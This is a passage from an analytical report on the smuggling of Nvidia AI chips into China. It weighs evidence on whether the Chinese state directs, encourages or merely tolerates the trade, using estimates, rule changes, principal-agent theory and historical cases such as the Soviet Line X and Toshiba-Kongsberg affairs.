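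Epoch AI's median estimate for 2024 alone is 169,000 chips, fairly close to the CNAS figure. This agreement is only weak confirmation, since Epoch AI modelled its vendor estimate on the CNAS one and used much of the same reporting. The median rises to 280,000 chips for 2025. The estimated computing power rises more, from 159,000 to 480,000 H100-equivalents, because smugglers had begun to bring in Blackwell chips.

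The biggest uncertainty is how much smuggling has gone unnoticed. Epoch AI estimates that journalists and authorities have probably found about a quarter of diverted computing power, but allows for anything from 10 to 80 per cent. For the same known cases, a 10 per cent detection rate implies eight times as much smuggling as an 80 per cent rate. Some allegations may be false, and some of the diverted chips may never have reached China. A few very large sellers could account for much of the total, and reporters might miss them.

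Either a ministry or 75 vendors with ordinary suppliers could organise the import of 140,000 chips a year, so the size of the trade alone doesn't show who is in charge. The simulations don't show that independent vendors dominate the trade, because that is one of their assumptions. Epoch AI's estimate that 82 per cent of smuggled chips pass through middlemen is based partly on the known diversion cases, all of which involved middlemen. Epoch AI acknowledges that journalists would find it harder to learn about schemes that end users run internally. A secret state channel that delivered servers straight to a laboratory would be just as hard to find.

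### Whether the trade follows US rules

Changes in US rules are a better test of this view than the size of the trade. If profit drives the trade, smuggling should grow when legal chips become scarce and shrink when they become available again. Tighter enforcement should raise the price of smuggled chips, because it reduces supply without reducing demand.

If the Chinese state planned the trade, it would supply chips to chosen users at close to cost. A surge in smuggling after a new restriction fits both views, because a state would also smuggle more when legal supply dried up. A fall in smuggling after Washington relaxes a rule is better evidence for the profit view, because a state might keep smuggling to build a stockpile even when it could buy chips legally.

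Before the US tightened its controls in October 2023, Nvidia could legally sell China the A800 and H800, versions of the A100 and H100 with slower connections between chips. Earlier that month, Grunewald and Aird guessed that smugglers would bring in only hundreds of restricted chips in 2023, and almost none if the legal versions were plentiful. They expected smuggling to increase if legal supply fell. The new rule then banned both versions, and the CNAS median estimate for 2024 was 140,000 smuggled chips.

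The profit view predicts this increase, but nobody measured it consistently. The 2023 figure was a guess with a range of 25 to 5,000, the 2024 figure came from a different method, and worldwide demand for AI chips was growing quickly anyway. Grunewald and Fist also point to Nvidia's sales to Singapore, which jumped shortly after the ban and made up 18 per cent of its revenue in 2024. They doubt that the region needed so many chips. However, Nvidia may bill customers in Singapore and ship their chips elsewhere. The price data are too sparse to show what happened to margins in the months around the change.

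In April 2025, Washington restricted the H20, cutting off a large legal supply. Chinese buyers had imported almost $18 billion of H20s since 2024, equivalent to about 220,000 H100s. Over the next three months, smugglers brought in more than $1 billion of Nvidia chips, according to a Financial Times investigation. Grey-market demand dipped after Washington lifted the restriction in July, as one would expect of private buyers, who stop paying a premium once they expect a legal alternative. An organisation building a stockpile would have had less reason to cut its purchases.

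Of the three rule changes, this one probably offers the best evidence for the profit view, but the evidence is thin. It relies on an impression of demand, not a count of sales, and there is no matching figure for the three months before April. The B200 was also becoming more widely available that spring, so smuggling might have grown even without the restriction. Beijing then limited H20 imports, and Epoch AI could not tell whether the grey market recovered.

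The opening of H200 sales in December 2025 should have been the clearest test of whether profit drives the trade, since a large legal supply would have undercut the smugglers, but Beijing held it up. Chinese authorities reportedly told technology companies to pause their orders (Nusca, 2026, *China reportedly tells tech firms to pause Nvidia H200 orders*), and customs officers blocked the chips at the border. Beijing planned to let some of the biggest AI companies buy a small number (Liu, *China Plans to Let Top AI Firms Buy Limited Amount of Nvidia*). By early September, Nvidia had sent a few under tight conditions (Fadilpasic, 2026, *Nvidia Finally Breaks Back Into The Chinese Market, But There's A Catch*).

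If profit drives the trade, smuggled chips should have stayed expensive while legal supply was so small, and they did. But the price of a smuggled B300 server rose from about $1.1 million in June to $2 million in September, which fits the profit view less well because Nvidia made $2.4 billion of licensed sales in the quarter to 25 October. It may be that H200s are a poor substitute for B300s and that many H200s never got past Hong Kong. Testing this would require monthly figures on smuggled volumes, which nobody has published.

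Enforcement has had a more visible effect than the H200 opening. After the March prosecution, prices in China rose much faster than in the United States. A crackdown would also disrupt a state-run supply line, but a state supplier selling at cost would have no reason to charge Chinese companies nearly twice as much.

The market also reacted quickly to the November 2026 rule on overseas data centres. Within about a week, sellers were offering thousands of B300s, some meant for data centres that rent to Chinese companies, and Asian operators were looking for American customers. B300 rents in China rose by nearly 10 per cent from mid-November to early December, while rents in the United States had fallen by about 7 per cent since October. The owners were evidently protecting their own businesses, since a planner in Beijing would have wanted those chips to keep serving Chinese developers. But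 this is evidence about renting, which was mostly lawful, more than about smuggling.

### Who could pay for orders worth billions

The picture of many small dealers fits the shops of Shenzhen better than it fits the largest alleged schemes. In Epoch AI's tally of allegations, Super Micro and Megaspeed together account for nearly nine-tenths of the computing power. Megaspeed alone imported $4.6 billion of Nvidia hardware, according to C4ADS, though only part of it is alleged to have gone missing. A small dealer can't finance purchases this large, and anyone who makes them will attract the attention of inspectors and police. Supporters of the view that the state directs the trade can reasonably ask who else could supply the money and the protection.

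On the commercial view, the customers can finance the trade, especially the large AI companies. A dealer doesn't need capital if the buyer pays in advance. WorldECR (2025) reports that in January 2025 a customer in Shanghai ordered more than a dozen Blackwell servers from a Shenzhen vendor and put about $3 million into an escrow account, where a third party holds the money until delivery. Grunewald and Fist, citing the technology publication The Information, describe a larger case in which a company in eastern China ordered about 2,400 H100s and supplied the $120 million to buy them. A broker in Malaysia helped the company set up a shell company there and rented space for the chips.

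Chinese companies also have enough money to pay for the whole trade. The Super Micro allegations imply a price of about $18,000 per H100-equivalent before any markup. At that price, Epoch AI's median estimate of 660,000 H100-equivalents would have cost about $12 billion. The total was probably higher, because older chips cost more for the same computing power and dealers add their margins. But Chinese buyers spent almost $18 billion on legal H20s over a shorter period. The founder of DeepSeek, one of China's leading AI developers, said that the chip bans were the problem and that money "has never been the problem for us."

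Large customers also have a reason to use intermediaries. Reuters's sources said that many Chinese technology companies avoid holding Nvidia hardware on their own books because they fear US sanctions. They can instead rent servers that another company owns. A long rental contract with a big AI company could help even a young cloud firm borrow the money for the hardware, much as a property developer can borrow against a signed lease.

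The evidence on protection is weaker. Inside China, dealers need little protection because reselling the chips is legal there. Abroad, a large customer can pay for lawyers and give a cloud company real business to show an inspector. The customer can't stop a prosecutor in Singapore or New York, but Beijing can't reliably do that either.

Even when an AI company paid for the chips, officials may have asked it to buy them, or a state bank may have lent it the money. The commercial explanation holds for a deal only if the company wanted the chips for its own business and found the dealer itself.

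## The view that the state encourages a trade it does not run

On the encouragement view, dealers and technology companies start and carry out the deals in much of the trade, while state bodies finance data centres, buy some of the chips and make it known that the country wants computing power. State bodies also help a few dealers, perhaps through the MSS working group, and leave most of them alone. For example, a county government might back a data centre and leave the contractor to find the Nvidia chips. It does not organise any smuggling, but it creates an order that the contractor may only be able to fill with smuggled chips.

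On this view, the trade would shrink if the state withdrew its money, orders and help, but private customers would keep it going. The same withdrawal would stop most of the trade if Beijing were directing it, and would change hardly anything if the trade were purely commercial.

Shops in China have sold smuggled chips openly, so officials clearly tolerate at least part of the trade. The claim that the state also encourages it adds something substantial only if state money, state buyers or state help are involved in a large share of the chip sales.

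### Relying on people with other aims

A government that wants chips might still prefer not to run the smuggling, because dealers are hard to manage. Economists call this a principal-agent problem, in which a principal relies on an agent whose aims differ from its own. The Australian Institute of International Affairs' *The China Model* explains that the theory began with managers and workers. Once a manager delegates a job, the worker's preferences, better information and freedom of action limit the manager's control. Chinese leaders have this problem with their agencies, and the agencies have it with companies and regional officials.

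Suppose an official asks a broker to get 100 B300 servers for a state laboratory. The broker knows what the servers cost abroad and which routes are open, but the official doesn't. The broker can exaggerate the price, blame a delay on customs, or sell the servers to a richer customer. The official can't easily check any of this, because the paperwork is deliberately falsified. It would be simpler for the state to let dealers take the risks and buy whatever arrives from them.

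Chinese law can compel companies to help the state, but the Atlantic Council's *Investigating China's economic coercion* warns that the party's command over Chinese firms "is not ironclad" and that they may not willingly take part in Beijing's plans.

### Norris's five conditions

In *Chinese Economic Statecraft* (2016), the political scientist William Norris used the principal-agent problem to explain when Beijing can control companies. The book builds on his doctoral thesis, *Economic Statecraft with Chinese Characteristics* (Norris, 2010). He argues that control is easier when the state and the companies have compatible goals, when the market has only a few firms, when the state is united, when it owns, manages or finances the companies, and when it has more money, staff and knowledge than they do.

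Chip dealers and the Chinese state both want chips to enter China, so the state doesn't need to order dealers to bring them in. But they disagree about how many. Dealers would rather sell as many as possible to anyone who pays, while the state also wants to protect China's own chipmakers. When it planned to let big AI companies buy a few H200s, each had to say how many it wanted and why, according to The Straits Times' *China to let AI firms buy Nvidia H200s, Information says* (2026).

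When the state and companies have the same goals, state control is hard to detect. Norris measures control by comparing what the state wanted with what the companies did. If Beijing wants 100,000 chips and dealers bring in 100,000 for profit, the result looks like perfect control even if no official spoke to a dealer. Norris recognises that trade can have strategic effects when the state is unaware of it or unable to control it, but he doesn't count that as statecraft.

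The market for smuggled chips is mostly too scattered to control. Newcomers can set up so cheaply that an official who disciplined one dealer would soon face another. But the largest alleged schemes, those involving Super Micro and Megaspeed, dominate the known allegations, and a ministry could supervise two supply lines fairly easily. If Beijing directs any of the trade, it most likely directs schemes of that size.

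In a review of the book, Jiakun Jack Zhang asks why a government that struggles to monitor a scattered market doesn't create more large state-owned firms instead. The same question applies to chips, since Beijing could have given the job to two or three state importers. One possible answer is that Washington would quickly have identified them and put them on the Entity List. Scattered private dealers are hard for Washington to stop for much the same reason that they are hard for Beijing to direct, so a government might prefer a trade it can't control very well.

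The Chinese state is also divided over Nvidia. *China drafts a $295bn AI data-centre plan to shut out Nvidia* (Constantin, 2026) describes a draft five-year plan for a national network of data centres using 80 per cent home-grown technology, but local governments have backed projects designed around Nvidia chips. If the intelligence officials are right, the MSS was helping companies to smuggle chips while customs officers were blocking H200s at the border. Different parts of the state were probably pursuing different aims, though this could all be a single policy in which smugglers supply the remaining 20 per cent for approved users.

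Beijing has little formal authority over most dealers, who are private and often work through companies abroad. Government funding could give officials influence in some cases, because people who depend on it have a reason to listen to them. About $3.6 billion of Chinese government money passed through companies linked to the family or business associates of Megaspeed's founder, according to The Hitavada's *China's spy agency made advanced AI chips priority* (2026).

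The state has far more money and staff than any dealer, and inside China its police could close the shops. But Norris also counts knowledge as a resource, and the dealers have more of it because they know the suppliers and freight agents in countries where Chinese police have no powers.

Zhang reads Norris as treating market structure and state unity as the two main conditions for state control, and the ordinary chip trade meets neither. On this theory, Beijing would struggle to run the whole trade but could probably direct a few large suppliers, especially any that rely on state funding.

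Norris developed the theory by studying state oil companies, sovereign wealth funds and trade with Taiwan, so it may not apply well to smugglers. Verma (2016), in *Book Review*, argues that Norris's evidence for state control of the national oil company CNPC in Sudan is circumstantial, and that he neglects informal networks. Zhou Yongkang, for example, ran CNPC before he joined the party's top leadership, where he became the company's patron. Personal ties could matter even more in the chip trade. A dealer with a friend in the local government might get help or requests that don't show up in ownership records.

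### How a national goal becomes an order for chips

A national goal can create demand for smuggled chips even if no one in Beijing mentions smuggling. Leaders such as Ding Xuexiang stress the importance of computing power, and local officials, who want investment anyway, compete to host data centres. In *Backlash vs boom*, the journalist Frank Chen (2026) describes a nationwide scramble in which some major cities have lost projects to towns and counties, amid concern that China is building too many data centres. The company that wins a site chooses its chips and a supplier works out how to get them, so the state's role may end before anyone discusses where the chips will come from.

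The best-documented example is in China's western deserts, where local governments approved a series of large data centres in the last quarter of 2024, according to The Asia Business Daily's *China Secures 115,000 Nvidia AI Chips to Build Data Centers*. In July 2025, Bloomberg examined investment approvals, tenders and company filings and found plans for 39 centres, mostly in Xinjiang and Qinghai, with more than 115,000 restricted Nvidia chips in total, according to Tom's Hardware's *China plans 39 AI data centers with 115,000 restricted Nvidia Hopper GPUs*. One state-owned site in Yiwu County, Xinjiang, was to have about 70 per cent of the capacity. Local officials offered investors a 20 per cent discount on electricity, along with money and housing for AI specialists.

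The operators said in their permit documents that they would use H100s and H200s, but didn't explain how they would get them. The US government was not allowing sales of either chip to China at the time. Officials who read the applications therefore had good reason to suspect that the chips would be smuggled, but approved the projects anyway.

Whether the chips arrived is much less clear. There was no direct proof that the operators had them, and people familiar with US investigations doubted that any network could supply more than 100,000. Two senior Biden administration officials put the number of restricted chips in all of China at about 25,000. Those doubts look weaker now, since Epoch AI's median estimate is that smugglers brought in 169,000 chips in 2024 alone. But a company that wants cheap land and electricity has a reason to list the most impressive chips in its application, whether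 or not it has a supplier.

Some public bodies have approved plans and also tried to buy restricted chips themselves. In July 2025, five months before Trump decided to allow H200 sales, a firm owned by the government of Binhai county in Jiangsu province issued a tender for 48 servers containing 384 H200s, for delivery by the end of the year. C4ADS also traced at least 56 restricted chips to purchases by Chinese universities and research institutes.

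Such projects appear to be common. In November 2026, Reuters reviewed more than 150 procurement notices, investment plans, contracts and company disclosures and found projects worth over 23 billion yuan ($3.2 billion) tied to restricted Nvidia chips, according to ChinaTechNews' *Nvidia Faces China AI Crisis as $3 Billion Pipeline Draws US Scrutiny* (2026). The projects included ventures backed by local governments and work by state-owned engineering groups. The total combines plans, signed contracts and finished installations, so it indicates demand more reliably than deliveries.

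These records are good evidence that state bodies add to the demand for smuggled chips. They do not show any official telling a dealer how to get the chips, which is what one would expect if the state only encouraged the trade. But nobody would put such an instruction in a public tender, so its absence is only weak evidence against state direction.

### Brokers who don't know their client

Alex Joske says the MSS uses commercial cover and may not tell people whom they work for. This makes it harder to distinguish encouragement from direction. According to Anadolu Ajansı, he was talking about front organisations and researchers that the ministry uses to gather information on foreign AI technology, so applying his point to chip purchases is an extrapolation, though a plausible one.

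The state is directing a deal if an MSS front company gives the broker his orders and can cancel the deal, whatever the broker believes. The state is only encouraging the deal if an MSS officer introduces the broker to a real cloud company, and that company decides what to buy. The broker's messages and bank records might look the same in both cases.

Ordinary state purchases are also hard to classify. The Binhai firm asked for servers from any supplier who could deliver them, and as far as is known it didn't give anyone the job of evading US controls. It was a customer, though it probably knew where the servers would have to come from. On a loose reading it was directing whoever answered its tender, but only in the sense that any customer can tell a seller what it wants and cancel the order.

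A broker who fills an order directed by the MSS may fill many others, including private ones. If the MSS cancels and he sells the servers to someone else, the ministry controlled that order but not his business. Finding that the MSS was one of his customers therefore wouldn't show who was behind his other sales.

### What would count against the encouragement view

The most serious objection to the encouragement view is that almost any finding can be made to fit it. Its supporters already accept that brokers work for profit and that the state pays, so evidence of either fits. They can explain the blocked H200s as the result of a divided state, and an MSS rescue of a smuggler as state help. Evidence doesn't support the view if the opposite finding would have fitted it too. The view also sounds sensible because it is a middle position, but that doesn't make it more likely to be true.

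This objection is right about the loose version of the view, which counts any toleration or any state customer as encouragement. The stronger version holds that state encouragement accounts for a large share of the trade, even though the state does not run it, and evidence could show that to be wrong.

This view would be wrong if state-owned and state-financed users took only a small share of the smuggled chips, say less than a tenth, and few dealers had any official help. The cut-off is arbitrary, but supporters should choose one before they see the figures. The case would also weaken if the data centres in Xinjiang and Qinghai were empty or used Huawei chips, because the local governments' plans would then have created little demand for smuggled ones. Sustained police action against dealers inside China would be evidence against even the weaker claim that the state tolerates them.

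Other findings would show that the view understates the state's role, such as evidence that a state body had paid to set up the first large networks, given dealers quotas, or decided which customers they could serve. Dealers might also all stop selling on Beijing's instructions while prices were still high, which they would be unlikely to do for commercial reasons. But fear of arrest could have the same effect, so investigators would also need evidence that the dealers had been taking instructions before they stopped.

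## What evidence would tell the views apart

The three views differ most over facts outsiders rarely see, such as who told a dealer what to buy. The table lists the evidence one would expect to find under each view. It applies to one smuggling network at a time, since a ministry could direct one network while dozens of others work for themselves.

| | State direction | State encouragement | Commercial evasion |
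|---|---|---|---|
| Who gives tasks | A state body tells dealers what to get and can call them off | Customers place the orders, and some of them are public bodies | Dealers and private customers decide |
| Who bears losses | The state covers many of them | The state rescues a few useful dealers, and the rest bear their own losses | Dealers, customers and lenders |
| Who gets the chips | Users the state has chosen, even if others would pay more | Public projects and private companies | Whoever pays most |
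| How Beijing treats dealers | It protects those with tasks and can stop the others | It tolerates most and helps some | It ignores them or polices them, but gives no help |
| Response to prices | Supply follows state targets, even at a loss | Supply follows prices, but state orders prop up demand | Supply rises and falls with the profit margin |
| Coordination between networks | Networks share targets or warnings through officials | A few share an official contact, and most compete | Networks compete, or cooperate when it pays |

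Only the evidence in the first row can settle the question by itself, because state direction means, in part, that the state assigns the tasks. The other rows are useful because such orders are secret, so investigators often have to infer them from their effects.

Suppose customs officers seize a $550,000 server. On the commercial view, the dealer loses the money, or the customer does if he paid in advance. If a ministry reimburses whoever lost the money, it probably regarded the shipment as its own. But it might instead be rescuing a dealer it finds useful, so the reimbursement would be strong evidence against the commercial view but weaker evidence against the encouragement view.

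Most price changes fit more than one view. *DeepSeek, Huawei, Export Controls, and the Future of the U.S.-China AI Race*, a report by the Washington think tank CSIS, cites reporting by The Information that there was effectively no demand for large-scale smuggling while Nvidia could legally sell China the A800 and H800. Private buyers had no reason to pay a premium during that period, and a ministry had little reason to smuggle. It would be more revealing if dealers kept bringing in chips that sold for less than they cost to deliver, because a private dealer would soon stop unless someone, perhaps a state building a stockpile, paid him to continue.

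Coordination is also hard to establish from outside. According to CSIS, The Information interviewed participants in eight H100 smuggling networks, each of which provided evidence of deals worth more than $100 million. Even if all eight used the same routes, they might have copied one another or hired the same freight agents. Simultaneous reactions wouldn't prove coordination either, since a public indictment could frighten all eight at once. But if several of them dropped a supplier on the same day, after a warning that only an intelligence service could have given, that would suggest a common handler.

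### Evidence that fits more than one view

Finding brokers who work only for money doesn't show that the trade is private, because a ministry can use such brokers too. False paperwork isn't evidence of a state operation either. Anyone who ships controlled chips to China without a licence has to hide the destination, whether he works for a ministry, a cloud company or himself. Shell companies and relabelled boxes show that people knew they were evading the controls, and can help investigators find the person who paid, but the deception itself is to be expected on all three views.

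Even a military end user would not be enough to show that the state directed a workaround, because a laboratory of the People's Liberation Army (PLA), China's armed forces, can buy from an ordinary dealer just as a university can. Investigators would need to find that the PLA or another state body had assigned someone to get the chips past the controls.

This problem also arises with Chinese chip suppliers that hide their ties to Huawei, because the concealment would look the same whether they acted for themselves or for the state. Experts told Kharon, a research firm that tracks sanctions risks, that such companies might fear US sanctions and the loss of investors, or might be shielding Huawei at the government's direction.

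### An illustrative calculation

A likelihood ratio measures how strongly an observation favours one explanation over another by dividing the observation's probability under the first by its probability under the second. The ratios below are illustrative and compare state direction with commercial evasion for a single network.

| What investigators find | Probability under direction | Probability under commercial evasion | Likelihood ratio |
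|---|---|---|---|
| False shipping papers | 95% | 90% | about 1.06 |
| Proof that a ministry ordered the servers and repaid the dealer when customs seized them | 10% | 0.2% | 50 |

The evidence in the second row is unlikely to appear even if the state is directing the workarounds, because a ministry would hide such records well. If companies are evading the controls for their own profit, it could appear only through a mistake or a forgery.

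Suppose an analyst initially gives state direction a 20 per cent chance and commercial evasion 80 per cent, or odds of 1 to 4. He updates by multiplying the odds by the likelihood ratio. The false papers raise the odds from 0.25 to about 0.26, and the probability of state direction from 20 to 21 per cent. The ministry's records raise the odds to 12.5 and the probability to about 93 per cent.

If investigators look for such records and find none, the likelihood ratio is 90 per cent divided by 99.8 per cent, or about 0.9. The probability of state direction then falls only to about 18 per cent. A failed search would lower it more if the investigators had a better chance of finding the records.

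Weak evidence adds up slowly when the pieces share a cause. A dealer who falsifies one invoice will falsify others for the same reason, so a hundred false invoices from one dealer are barely stronger evidence than one. If each has a likelihood ratio of 1.06, multiplying the ratios gives more than 200, but that calculation wrongly treats the invoices as independent.

The encouragement view complicates the second row. If a ministry that merely encouraged the trade had a 2 per cent chance of leaving similar records, the ratio of direction to encouragement would be 5, not 50. Evidence that rules out a purely private trade may therefore leave real doubt about whether the state ran it.

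### The Soviet programme

In the Soviet case, documents eventually proved that the state directed efforts to obtain Western technology. *Soviet Acquisition of Militarily Significant Western Technology* (US Office of the Secretary of Defense, 1985) describes two programmes for obtaining Western goods, one for samples and documents and the other for equipment in bulk.

The Military-Industrial Commission (VPK in its Russian initials), made up of the heads of the main arms-producing ministries, ran the first. Weapons designers in 12 industries asked for Western equipment and documents, and the commission compiled the requests it approved into lists. Entries gave the technology, the ministry that wanted it, the most that could be spent on it and the agency that had to get it. For example, in the mid-1970s the Ministry of the Radio Industry wanted technical documents on the IBM 370, a large American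 computer, and the KGB, the Soviet security and intelligence service, got the task.

The commission had about half a billion roubles a year for these purchases, or roughly $1.4 billion in 1980. It allotted more than 1.25 million roubles to one American torpedo, the MK 46. Each year it reported to the Council of Ministers and the party's Central Committee how many requests had been filled and how many roubles saved.

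In the early 1980s the commission issued more than 3,500 requests a year, and its collectors satisfied about a third of them. Between 1976 and 1980 they brought in more than 30,000 pieces of equipment and 400,000 documents. The KGB, the military intelligence service (GRU) and their East European partners filled 60 to 70 per cent of the requests that were fully satisfied in those years. They also supplied about 90 per cent of the acquisitions that Soviet officials thought most significant.

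The Pentagon had an interest in making the threat look large, and it acknowledged that Soviet managers tended to inflate their savings. But the case for state direction depends on the lists rather than the savings, and the lists show a state body setting goals, assigning them to named agencies and controlling the money.

Directorate T, which the Soviet leadership set up in 1970, handled the KGB's part of the work, with Line X as its operating arm abroad. The Pentagon estimated that the directorate had about 1,000 officers, nearly 300 of them posted abroad. Spying was partly a fallback. According to the CIA's *Soviet Acquisitions of Western Technology and Its National Security Implications* (1982), a state committee oversaw legal purchases and gave intelligence officers the job when open methods failed.

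Gus Weiss worked on technology policy at the White House in the 1970s. In *The Farewell Dossier*, he recalls that he and a few colleagues suspected a Soviet master plan because of what Soviet delegations did on visits to American factories, but they struggled to convince Washington. Officials in charge of intelligence priorities replied that there was "no evidence" of a grand design and that they had no sources.

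The proof came in 1981 from Vladimir Vetrov, a KGB colonel who evaluated the material that Line X collected. Under the codename Farewell, he gave French intelligence 4,000 KGB documents, which France passed to the United States. The documents identified more than 200 Line X officers at ten KGB stations in the West and set out the programme's goals, achievements and unfilled requests. Weiss says that Line X met between two-thirds and three-quarters of its requests. The Pentagon's figure is one-third, perhaps because it covers all the collecting agencies and only one year at a time.

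The second programme resembles the chip trade more closely. The Ministry of Foreign Trade and the intelligence services used it to buy equipment in bulk for factories. They obtained more than 2,500 major pieces of Western chipmaking equipment between the early 1970s and the early 1980s. The Office of the Secretary of Defense identified over 300 firms in more than 30 countries that took part in such diversions.

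Many of the people who carried out these deals were private traders, whom the Pentagon called "diverters-for-hire". They worked for a fee or a commission and arranged the front companies, purchases and shipping themselves. They cared little whether the customer was a trade official or an intelligence officer. The Soviets paid "lucrative, but not outrageous prices", usually through a letter of credit, and agreed many of the contracts in Moscow, where Western police could not observe them.

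Richard Mueller, a West German trader, was the Pentagon's main example. West Germany and the United States wanted him in 1985 over alleged illegal exports. The Pentagon said he once had more than 75 firms and delivered computers and chipmaking equipment worth tens of millions of dollars to the Soviets between 1978 and 1983.

Traders like these would look much the same as commercial smugglers. They chose their own methods, made a profit and took most of the legal risk, since the Soviets faced little or none. This makes the table's row on losses an unreliable guide, because a state can direct a deal and still leave the middleman to bear the consequences when it fails. The evidence of state direction was on the buyer's side, in the offices that placed the orders and supplied the money.

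An unexplained shipment to Shenzhen today is much weaker evidence of a state order than one to Leningrad was in 1980. The Soviet state owned the factories and controlled foreign trade, so nearly every smuggled machine had a state customer. China has large private companies that want chips for their own businesses and can pay for them.

### Toshiba and Kongsberg

One Soviet purchase shows how a state buyer and profit-seeking sellers can take part in the same deal. King's College London's *The Toshiba-Kongsberg case* (2014) traces it to Tekmashimport, a Soviet trade organisation with KGB connections. Tekmashimport wanted machines that could cut smoother propellers, which would make submarines quieter and harder to track. It approached Wako Koeki, a small Japanese trading company with an office in Moscow, which then approached Toshiba Machine, a Toshiba Corporation subsidiary. C. Itoh, one of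 Japan's largest trading houses, brokered the sale.

In April 1981 Toshiba Machine sold the Soviet Union four milling machines for $17.4 million, each able to move its cutting tools along nine axes at once. The United States and its allies had agreed, in a committee called COCOM, to ban sales of milling machines with three or more axes to the Soviet bloc. Toshiba Machine told the Japanese government that its machines had only two axes and would go to a civilian plant. Kongsberg, a Norwegian firm, supplied the computers that controlled them and told its own government a similar story. In 1983 Toshiba Machine sold the Soviets four more milling machines, disguised as drilling machines, for $10.7 million.

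Toshiba Machine, a Toshiba subsidiary, made its illegal sales to the Soviet Union for profit. Lawyers Toshiba hired to investigate found that the subsidiary had made the sales knowingly, with approval "at the highest level", according to The Christian Science Monitor. A Japanese court convicted the subsidiary and two of its executives. The Los Angeles Times' *Toshiba Unit, 2 Executives Guilty in Export Case* reported that Japanese investigators believed the KGB had initiated the deal.

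An investigator who looked only at the sellers would have found a commercial crime, with correspondence about prices and delivery dates. To find the Soviet state's role, the investigator would have had to trace the order back through Wako Koeki to Tekmashimport, which was buying for the state and knew the goods were under embargo.

The Kongsberg case also shows why it is risky to infer state direction from state ownership. The Norwegian state owned the company, but Norway was a NATO member and is unlikely to have ordered it to help make Soviet submarines quieter. Chinese state-owned firms that buy smuggled chips, by contrast, are acting in line with Beijing's wish for more computing power, but a manager may still break another country's export rules for the company's benefit, without instructions from the state.

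US officials first received intelligence about the machines in 1986, according to *The Toshiba Case* (1990), an article in the CIA's journal by an analyst who worked on the case. Japan denied the allegations three times before admitting the violation in mid-1987. Accounts of the discovery differ. In one, a Wako Koeki employee reported the deal to COCOM after trying to blackmail his colleagues. In another, the Pentagon noticed that Soviet submarines had become quieter and traced the change to the machines. The second account is less convincing because US officials made conflicting statements about whether the propellers improved before or after the sale.

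The CIA then found evidence that the parent company had been transferring chip technology to Eastern Europe since at least 1979. The analyst called this evidence "strong but not conclusive". Toshiba's critics in Congress used it anyway, while a senior defence official complained that the CIA should brief only what it could prove in court. Japan denied this allegation too. The intelligence account of the MSS working group may likewise be true even if it could not be proved in court.

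### Huawei's chips from TSMC

Huawei is the best Chinese comparison because its ties to the state are extensive and some are on public record. It has also obtained controlled goods on a very large scale.

TSMC stopped supplying Huawei directly in September 2020 because of US controls. In October 2024, the Canadian firm TechInsights took apart a Huawei Ascend 910B AI processor and found a TSMC-made chip inside. The chip reportedly matched one that TSMC had been making for Sophgo, a Chinese chip designer (Evertiq, *Loopholes in US sanctions?*). TSMC informed the US and Taiwanese governments and suspended shipments to Sophgo. Sophgo is an affiliate of Bitmain, which sells bitcoin-mining machines. Sophgo has denied any direct or indirect business with Huawei, according to The Edge Malaysia.

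Government officials told CSIS that TSMC had made more than 2 million dies for the 910B, and that Huawei now had all of them. A die is the piece of silicon that does the computing. According to a post on the industry forum SemiWiki, Dylan Patel of the research firm SemiAnalysis put the number higher, at about 2.9 million dies from $500 million of wafers bought through Sophgo. That would be about $170 per die.

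Huawei's later processor, the 910C, uses two of these dies, and about a quarter of the units fail during assembly. If Huawei had enough memory chips, two million dies would yield about 750,000 working processors, and 2.9 million would yield nearly 1.1 million. DeepSeek reportedly found that a 910C has about 60 per cent of an H100's performance when running AI models. On that measure, the dies could provide as much computing power as roughly 450,000 to 650,000 H100s. This route may have given China nearly as much computing power as all the smuggled Nvidia chips, based on Epoch AI's median estimate of the amount smuggled.

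Physical evidence has since strengthened the case. Bloomberg Government's *Huawei Used TSMC, Samsung, SK Hynix Components in Top AI Chips* (2025) reports that TechInsights also found TSMC dies in several 910C samples. The US Commerce Department investigated TSMC, which could face a penalty of $1 billion or more, according to the South China Morning Post's *TSMC could face US$1 billion fine over chip*. A fine can be up to twice the value of the illegal sales, so a $1 billion fine would be consistent with Patel's estimate of $500 million.

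But taking a processor apart reveals who made the chip, not who ordered the deception. In January 2025 BIS added Sophgo and other companies to the Entity List, and its press release accused them of "acting at the behest of Beijing". The formal grounds for the listing were narrower. The law firm Thompson Hine summarises them as supplying Chinese public security users and posing a risk of diversion to Huawei, neither of which requires an order from Beijing.

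Sophgo's known links to the state are mostly as a supplier. Its customers include local governments, state universities and state-owned firms such as China Telecom, according to PhoneArena's *U.S. will blacklist company whose TSMC chip was discovered*. No public record shows any of them asking Sophgo to get chips for Huawei.

Huawei had strong commercial reasons to want the dies. It had designed an AI chip but lost its manufacturer when the 2020 controls cut it off from TSMC. At the time, it was preparing to benefit from an order by the party's central office that told government agencies and many state-owned companies to replace foreign technology within three years. The order is good evidence that the state created demand for Huawei's products, but it doesn't show that officials arranged the supply from TSMC. The fact that the dies went to a company the state favours doesn't show this either,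 because they followed Huawei's own design and were of little use to anyone else.

The route has since narrowed. *TSMC reportedly pauses shipments to Chinese designers* (Morales, 2026) describes a wider halt in November, after BIS stopped chip factories from relying on what customers themselves reported about a design's performance. Epoch AI expects Huawei's main AI chip for 2026, the Ascend 950, to depend much more on SMIC, China's leading chip manufacturer.

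### State money in Huawei's chip plants

The state's role is much more visible in the factories linked to Huawei. The Semiconductor Industry Association, a US trade body, estimated that Huawei was receiving $30 billion in government support. It said the company had bought at least two existing plants and was building three more, according to Evertiq's *Huawei's building a secret chip manufacturing network*. The association represents some of Huawei's competitors, and its estimate does not come from a government budget.

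Ownership is easier to document. DIGITIMES, a Taiwanese technology publication, names the companies through which Huawei's chip operations run, including SiEn in Qingdao and PXW, SwaySure and Pensun in Shenzhen. Most companies in the network are state-owned or backed by local governments, so public money is paying for some of the factories meant to replace Huawei's foreign suppliers.

Secretly buying controlled machines for Huawei without a licence breaks US rules, though building a domestic chip plant doesn't. If a state-owned plant bought machines this way, a state body would be taking part in the evasion more directly than if it bought servers from a dealer. The association alleged that Huawei was using a hidden network in this way to avoid US sanctions, but its estimate of state support doesn't show who chose the method.

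It is also unclear whether the state or Huawei is leading the effort. In February 2025 Huawei's founder, Ren Zhengfei, told Xi Jinping that he was leading a network of more than 2,000 Chinese companies that aimed to make China more than 70 per cent self-sufficient across the chip supply chain by 2028. This is direct evidence that Xi knew of the effort. But by Ren's account Huawei was coordinating the companies, and a powerful firm can use state money to pursue its own plans. Chris Miller, a historian of the chip industry, told Kharon that Huawei is also big enough to fund start-ups and be their main customer.

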